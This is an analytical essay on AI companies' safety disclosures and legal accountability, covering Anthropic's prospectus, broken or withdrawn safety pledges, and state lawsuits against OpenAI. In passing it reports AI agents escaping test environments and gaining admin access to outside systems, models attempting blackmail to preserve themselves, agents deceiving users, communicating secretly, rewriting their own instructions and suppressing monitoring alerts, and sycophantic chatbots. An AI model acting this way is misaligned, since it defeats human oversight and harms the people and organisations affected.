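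Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But when a television interviewer asked him in September whether AI could kill everyone, he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). His percentages are more alarming than the prospectus's warning, and he was not required to give them under securities rules.

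### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its prospectus had more than 250 pages, including 38 pages of risk factors that covered the company's other businesses as well as AI. Page counts are a poor measure of candour because they include repetition, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic repeats much of its material many times.

SpaceX warned investors that some modes of its AI products are harsher and more irreverent than the standard ones. It listed risks such as misinformation, nonconsensual sexual images, and regulatory action. By contrast, xAI's safety framework lacks specific capability thresholds, and users had no transparency report when xAI released Grok 4.5, according to the Midas Project.

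OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By 5 December, it had not set a listing date. It must publish the statement at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors, and outsiders can then compare the statement with OpenAI's unusually detailed system cards.

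Publicly traded developers have warned investors about AI for years. Microsoft wrote in its 2018 annual report that AI algorithms may be flawed and that datasets may contain biased information. The warning was true, but investors could learn almost nothing from it about any particular product.

### Risks that have already happened

In March 2018, Google discovered that a fault in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not mention this in its next two quarterly reports. It referred investors to its earlier warnings that such problems *could* occur and said those warnings had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the fault that October, and shareholders sued.

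The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let the shareholders' main claims proceed in *In re Alphabet* (2021). It held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. The court decided only whether the shareholders' case was plausible, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same question can be asked of Anthropic's warnings:

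| Risk | What had happened by 26 October 2026 | How Anthropic presented it to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Models enter outside systems without permission | Four models had done so during tests | As past events |
| Attackers misuse its models | Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets | As a past event and a continuing risk |
| Security concerns delay training | Anthropic had delayed a new base model by more than a month | As a past event that could recur |
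| Models try to preserve themselves | Models had attempted blackmail in staged tests | As observed behaviour and a continuing risk |
| Someone disables safeguards by accident | Contractors' conversations had bypassed the weapons filters for eleven months | As something that may happen, in NDTV Profit's summary |

In describing the break-ins to investors, Anthropic said that the models had worked for between 10 and 34 hours, and that one had used a password it found to become an administrator of another organisation's system and reach someone's personal data. Anthropic had already published accounts of the break-ins in July and September, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* calls the incidents previously undisclosed.

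In both newspapers' accounts of the prospectus, Anthropic blames a configuration error in a partner's tests and reports no evidence that the models were trying to escape oversight. Its September assessment had also found fault with Mythos 5's reasoning. This matters to investors because configuring the test environment better would fix the connection but not the model's tendency to explain away warning signs. The *Alphabet* test does not settle whether an explanation is complete, though the general rule against misleading omissions could apply.

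The warning about disabled safeguards is closer to the wording in *Alphabet*. A court would ask whether Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month failure elsewhere in the prospectus, and whether a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Unlike Alphabet, which had kept its fault secret, Anthropic had described the missing filters in its August risk report, so the market could already have known about them.

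### Candour for investors, and everyone else

Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told the Associated Press that American listing rules oblige companies to set out risks "in a very clear way". There is some evidence that Anthropic did so. It told investors that it had delayed training a new model to improve its protection against theft, which the press had not previously reported. According to Hindustan Times, the published prospectus also contained more about risks than a confidential version that Reuters had seen. Anthropic learned of the break-ins after it submitted its first draft in June, so they may explain some of the added material.

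The process also gives SEC staff the job of questioning the company. Anthropic (2026) said in June that it could go public only after the SEC completed its review. In such reviews, staff send the company written comments and expect answers, and the SEC later publishes the letters. The SEC's role is close to that of the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability. But the SEC checks whether a company has told investors what the rules require, and its staff do not test AI models. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

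The same rules can make a company less willing to answer questions from anyone else. When a columnist asked Anthropic about its prospectus, it declined to comment, citing restrictions on what companies may say during an offering, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic also told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". This is the fear of being punished for frankness that Karnofsky describes.

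Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus counts harm to other people only where it might cost Anthropic money. The prospectus's wording supports him. Anthropic warned that models developing too fast for its safety measures could lead to safety incidents and "adversely affect our business". It also presented the training delay as a threat to revenue. People outside the company have a different reason to care about the delay, because a thief could run a stolen model without any safeguards.

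Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to the public. He bases this on a register of 103 AI risks he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Some of his examples, such as a Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud, have no evident connection to Anthropic, so it is hard to fault the company for leaving them out. The loss of skills among people who rely on AI is a better example, because Anthropic's own customers could well experience it and he found that the prospectus never mentions it.

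Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. This does not fully answer Chakravorti, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance. A hospital that lost its computers to an attacker using Claude could not bring such a case. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

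Shareholders have limited power too. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, and a trust of people without a financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders can sell or sue, but they cannot vote the managers out. Shareholders also might not want more caution. NTV reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in December that becoming a public company would bring closer scrutiny of its business metrics, and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months.

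Each reading is partly right. Investor law penalizes companies for leaving out an event that could move the share price, and this seems to have produced a fuller list of what can go wrong than Anthropic's system cards contain. But it does not require companies to disclose the test results, thresholds and failure rates that someone, such as a hospital, would need to check whether a model is safe.

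Anthropic's listing may also change the legal status of its system cards. Investors in a listed company can sue over misleading statements outside the prospectus if those statements affected the share price, though they must prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. If a system card called a model's safeguards strong while the company knew they had failed, shareholders who lost money could have a claim. People the model harmed would need another legal basis to sue.

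## What has happened when a claim or promise failed

Critics and state prosecutors have accused several AI developers of breaking safety promises or misleading people about safety. As of early December 2026, no court was reported to have ruled on whether any of the main accusations was true. The consequences so far are criticism, investigations and undecided lawsuits.

Most of the legal record concerns OpenAI, because at least 12 states have sued it. The states say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, which makes OpenAI an obvious target. The record on Google and Anthropic is mostly public criticism.

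### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it called the model its most capable yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three sets of promises that the omission appeared to break. Google had accepted the White House commitments in 2023, a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, and all three call for public reports on what models can and cannot do.

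Google DeepMind replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later it had not published one. It also did not answer Nolan and Kahn's question about whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release "experimental" and would publish a card when it made the model generally available. That answer is weak, because the public could already use the model. But the White House text sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it was late without having broken its promise.

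Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to say when it would publish future safety reports. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments. The signatories could embarrass the company, but the commitments gave them no power to demand a fuller reply.

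Google received some bad publicity but no penalty. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it did publish a model card and a separate report under its safety framework. The criticism may have contributed to this, though California had also just passed a law that would soon require developers to publish such reports by the time they deploy a new model. The same delay today could therefore lead to a lawsuit.

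Companies other than Google also fell behind. Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing the tool, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment before having to act on it, in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

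Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone in those circumstances. Karnofsky instead thought the old pledge put staff under pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities.

One objection to Kaplan is that Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. A pledge to pause matters most when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic dropped its pledge as its models were approaching the thresholds that could have triggered a pause. Chris Painter of METR told Time he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

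Nobody outside Anthropic could block the change. California's law allows such revisions, so a company takes less legal risk by withdrawing an inconvenient promise than by breaking it.

There is little sign that customers or investors punished Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still gave it their highest overall grade in July, and it raised $81 billion from investors in November. Some people may trust its other commitments less, but neither the grade nor the funding would show that.

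### The allegation under California's AI law

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which as a precaution it treated as High in cybersecurity. Days later, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

The group argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. It said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with High hacking ability, and that OpenAI had classified this model as High but had not put those safeguards in place.

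OpenAI denied this and said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It said its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High hacking ability and the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability.

A court might accept that explanation if the text reasonably supports it. But OpenAI wrote the text, and the duty to follow a framework would mean little if a developer could always say afterwards that it had meant something narrower. The case also shows that a hedge can have legal weight, since the critics' argument depended first on OpenAI's admission that it was unsure about the model.

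Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. His office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating, and no lawsuit over this allegation had become public by early December.

### What eight states call deceptive

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court in their own state. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that large passages of the complaints are identical because the states coordinated and share lawyers.

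The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety about a harmful product. The states object to several kinds of statement:

- that ChatGPT is safe for young people, including assurances aimed at their parents
- that it undergoes adequate safety testing
- that it is "trustworthy and reliable"
- that it suits users aged 12 or 13 and over, as OpenAI's age ratings for the app indicated

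West Virginia also alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing ChatGPT "puts safety first" (Schulz, 2026, *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws*).

The states contrast these statements with cases in which they say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions, or encouraged suicide and violence. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and keep using it. They also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

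OpenAI could argue that "puts safety first" is only vague praise. A claim about testing is harder to defend, because the states can demand records of which tests OpenAI ran, when it ran them and what staff thought of the results. Bernard and Hendrix report that several whistleblowers have described insufficient testing before releases.

The states also cite an unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of computing power on safety research. They presumably mean OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This is the most precise of the promises in dispute, but the states use it as part of a wider argument that OpenAI kept up a façade of safety. Parents choosing a chatbot may never have heard of the pledge, so even if OpenAI clearly broke it, the states might struggle to show that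 it affected what customers did.

### Admissions as evidence

The eight states suing OpenAI use its account of the Hugging Face break-in against it, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026) quotes Kansas's list of agents that deceived users, developed secret ways to communicate and wrote themselves new instructions. OpenAI had disclosed at least one of these cases itself in September, when it published its first misalignment reports.

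Other states have done the same. Oregon, which sued in November, quotes Sam Altman's remark that young people rely on ChatGPT too much and that this "feels really bad to me". California cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. It also cites a research report from the following month in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

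Admissions like these help prosecutors show what a company knew. That matters in Oregon, which seeks a civil penalty for each *wilful* violation of its trade practices law. Altman's remark would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it was unaware of the concern, though the remark does not establish that ChatGPT harmed anyone.

This supports both Karnofsky's hope that outsiders will use what companies admit and his worry that frankness will be punished. The punishment is not only for frankness, though. California also attacks OpenAI for a "lack of transparency", so publishing less would not have kept the company out of court. The admissions in these examples are also mostly incident reports and remarks by an executive. These are more useful to a prosecutor than a system card caveat such as "we cannot rule out", because an incident report records what happened rather than what the company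 did not know.

### What the states want, and OpenAI's answer

The states are seeking civil penalties and orders to stop OpenAI from making misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. Some also want it to delete personal information that they say it took unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) adds that the states want damages and any profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed.

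Arkansas goes furthest. TheWrap reports that the state wants to restrict OpenAI's advanced testing and its development of self-improving models until the company has more safeguards. Such an order would go beyond correcting a false statement by letting a state court influence which models a company may build.

OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said that "while no system can be perfect," it would keep working with experts and adding safeguards. It also asked for policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

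The remark about perfection does not address the main charge, because the states need to show only that OpenAI's claims would mislead reasonable customers, not that it promised a perfect product. The remark would also be true whatever ChatGPT's failure rate.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August, with more than 200 prompts that it thought called for a crisis response. In 25% of cases, the chatbot didn't offer a hotline, a named professional or any other medical resource. Oregon cites this result, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). With 200 prompts, the margin of sampling error is about six percentage points, so the true rate for prompts like these is probably between 19% and 31%. OpenAI could still dispute whether the prompts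 resemble what teenagers write, or whether all of them called for a crisis response.

OpenAI's better defence is that all the incidents in the eight complaints may have happened before the teenagers' version appeared, a point made in an Associated Press report carried by Arab News. If so, the lawsuits concern a product that OpenAI has since changed, although the states doubt that the new version is any safer. Later improvements would not excuse earlier deception, but a court might see less need to order changes.

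OpenAI also says that users under 18 need a parent's permission. Oregon replies that until August 2026, anyone over 13 could sign up without confirming that a parent had agreed. The court should be able to settle this dispute fairly easily by looking at how registration worked.

### Florida's suit and the only ruling

Florida had sued first, on 1 June 2026, and named Altman personally as well as the company. Its 83-page complaint begins with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, which describes ChatGPT as "Built with safety in mind", according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so", rejecting that description.

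"Built with safety in mind" describes an intention, and OpenAI could support the phrase by showing that it worked on safety. Florida will have to persuade the court that parents understood the phrase as an assurance about the product. The state alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored warnings from inside and outside the company. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and says the chatbot only provided factual information.

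Consumer law could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53, which allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Florida's consumer law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so if a court counted 10,000 misled parents as separate violations, the maximum would be $100 million. This figure is only an illustration, because courts have some freedom in how they count violations.

The only ruling reported in any of these state suits is procedural. In September, a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). This was a setback for OpenAI, because only a defendant can move a case from state to federal court, but the judge did not decide whether the company had deceived anyone. Writing about the eight later suits on 4 December, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) still reported allegations but no findings.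 Because each case is in a different state's courts, judges could reach different conclusions about the same statement.

Later in October, Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT's safety. Oregon followed on 17 November and put its losses at at least $2.035 billion. According to Freedom Bunker, that figure depends on how many children in Oregon use ChatGPT or have access to it. It is therefore an opening demand, and many of those children may not have been harmed.

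### California's claim about testing

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. Its complaint is the most closely related to system cards because it concerns how OpenAI tests its models. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". California alleges that, for weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment.

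Those are California's words for OpenAI's assurance, so the court will have to examine what the company wrote. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, that promise is specific enough to be disproved with the company's own records. OpenAI has already published some of the evidence, including warning signs that staff saw in May and June.

The two sides also seem to differ on how OpenAI learned of the break-in. California writes that OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its published chronology that its own monitoring raised the alert. Documents and sworn testimony could settle this.

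California says OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and blog posts. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and engaged constructively with the state. It adds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

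That last point is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. Days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in a single case, seeking to halt further AI development on the grounds that the companies cannot adequately control what they build. But other companies' failures would not make a false statement by OpenAI true.

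The title page of California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One advantage of the older laws in this case is that they let the state challenge the testing itself as well as statements about catastrophic risk.

### Inquiries in the United States and Europe

Many states began by asking for information. On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It covers advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and the chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating. A coalition of 15 states also demanded more information about the Hugging Face break-in.

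The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor their products. The FTC acted under its power to study an industry, so the inquiry cannot itself end in a penalty, though the answers could lead to a case. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also conducting a broader investigation of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and the FTC had not announced a case against either company.

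In Europe, the clearest public example is xAI's chatbot Grok. The European Commission asked the social network X for information about Grok in September 2025 and opened formal proceedings in January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its service, as European law on large online platforms requires. X could therefore be liable even if it never made a public promise about Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 35 American attorneys general also wrote to xAI about Grok that January, demanding stronger action against nonconsensual sexual images.

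In these inquiries, officials can require an answer, which the British legislators could not do when they wrote to Google. But if California is right about its subpoenas, a company can still respond for weeks without explaining much, and the state then has to ask a court for help.

### Whether specific promises cost more

| Claim or promise | How specific it was | Consequence by early December 2026 |
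|---|---|---|
| Google would report on major new models | Specific about content, but not about timing | Reputational: press criticism and the legislators' letter |
| Anthropic would pause without adequate safeguards | Fairly specific | Reputational: criticism, with no visible loss of investment |
| OpenAI would follow its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex | Specific, though OpenAI calls the wording ambiguous | Reputational: a public accusation, but no known lawsuit |
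| ChatGPT is safe and suitable for young people | Mostly vague | Legal: undecided suits from 11 states |
| OpenAI kept its tests under strict control | Specific, if California describes it accurately | Legal: an undecided suit from California |

OpenAI's vague assurances have so far brought it more legal trouble than the specific promises have brought any of the three companies, even though specific promises are easier to break. Critics spotted the alleged breaches of specific promises quickly, within days for GPT-5.3-Codex. But each company had a way to avoid being held to its promise. Google described its release as experimental, Anthropic replaced its policy, and OpenAI offered a narrower reading of its own text.

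The harm and the audience probably explain the lawsuits better than the precision of the wording does, so the lawsuits don't show that vague claims are riskier. The states sued over ChatGPT after deaths, and California sued after a break-in, but no one has shown that Google's late model card injured anybody. The customers whom consumer law protects are also much more likely to have seen a line on a page for parents than a clause in a safety framework. OpenAI may also defeat some of the legal claims because its statements were vague.

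Commercial consequences are harder to find. The suits arrived while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, so potential buyers will want to know how much it might have to pay. Meta's experience suggests the amount could be large. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over social media's effects on young people, and promised stronger protections for children. But it settled only after a trial had begun, and the cases against OpenAI have not reached trial.
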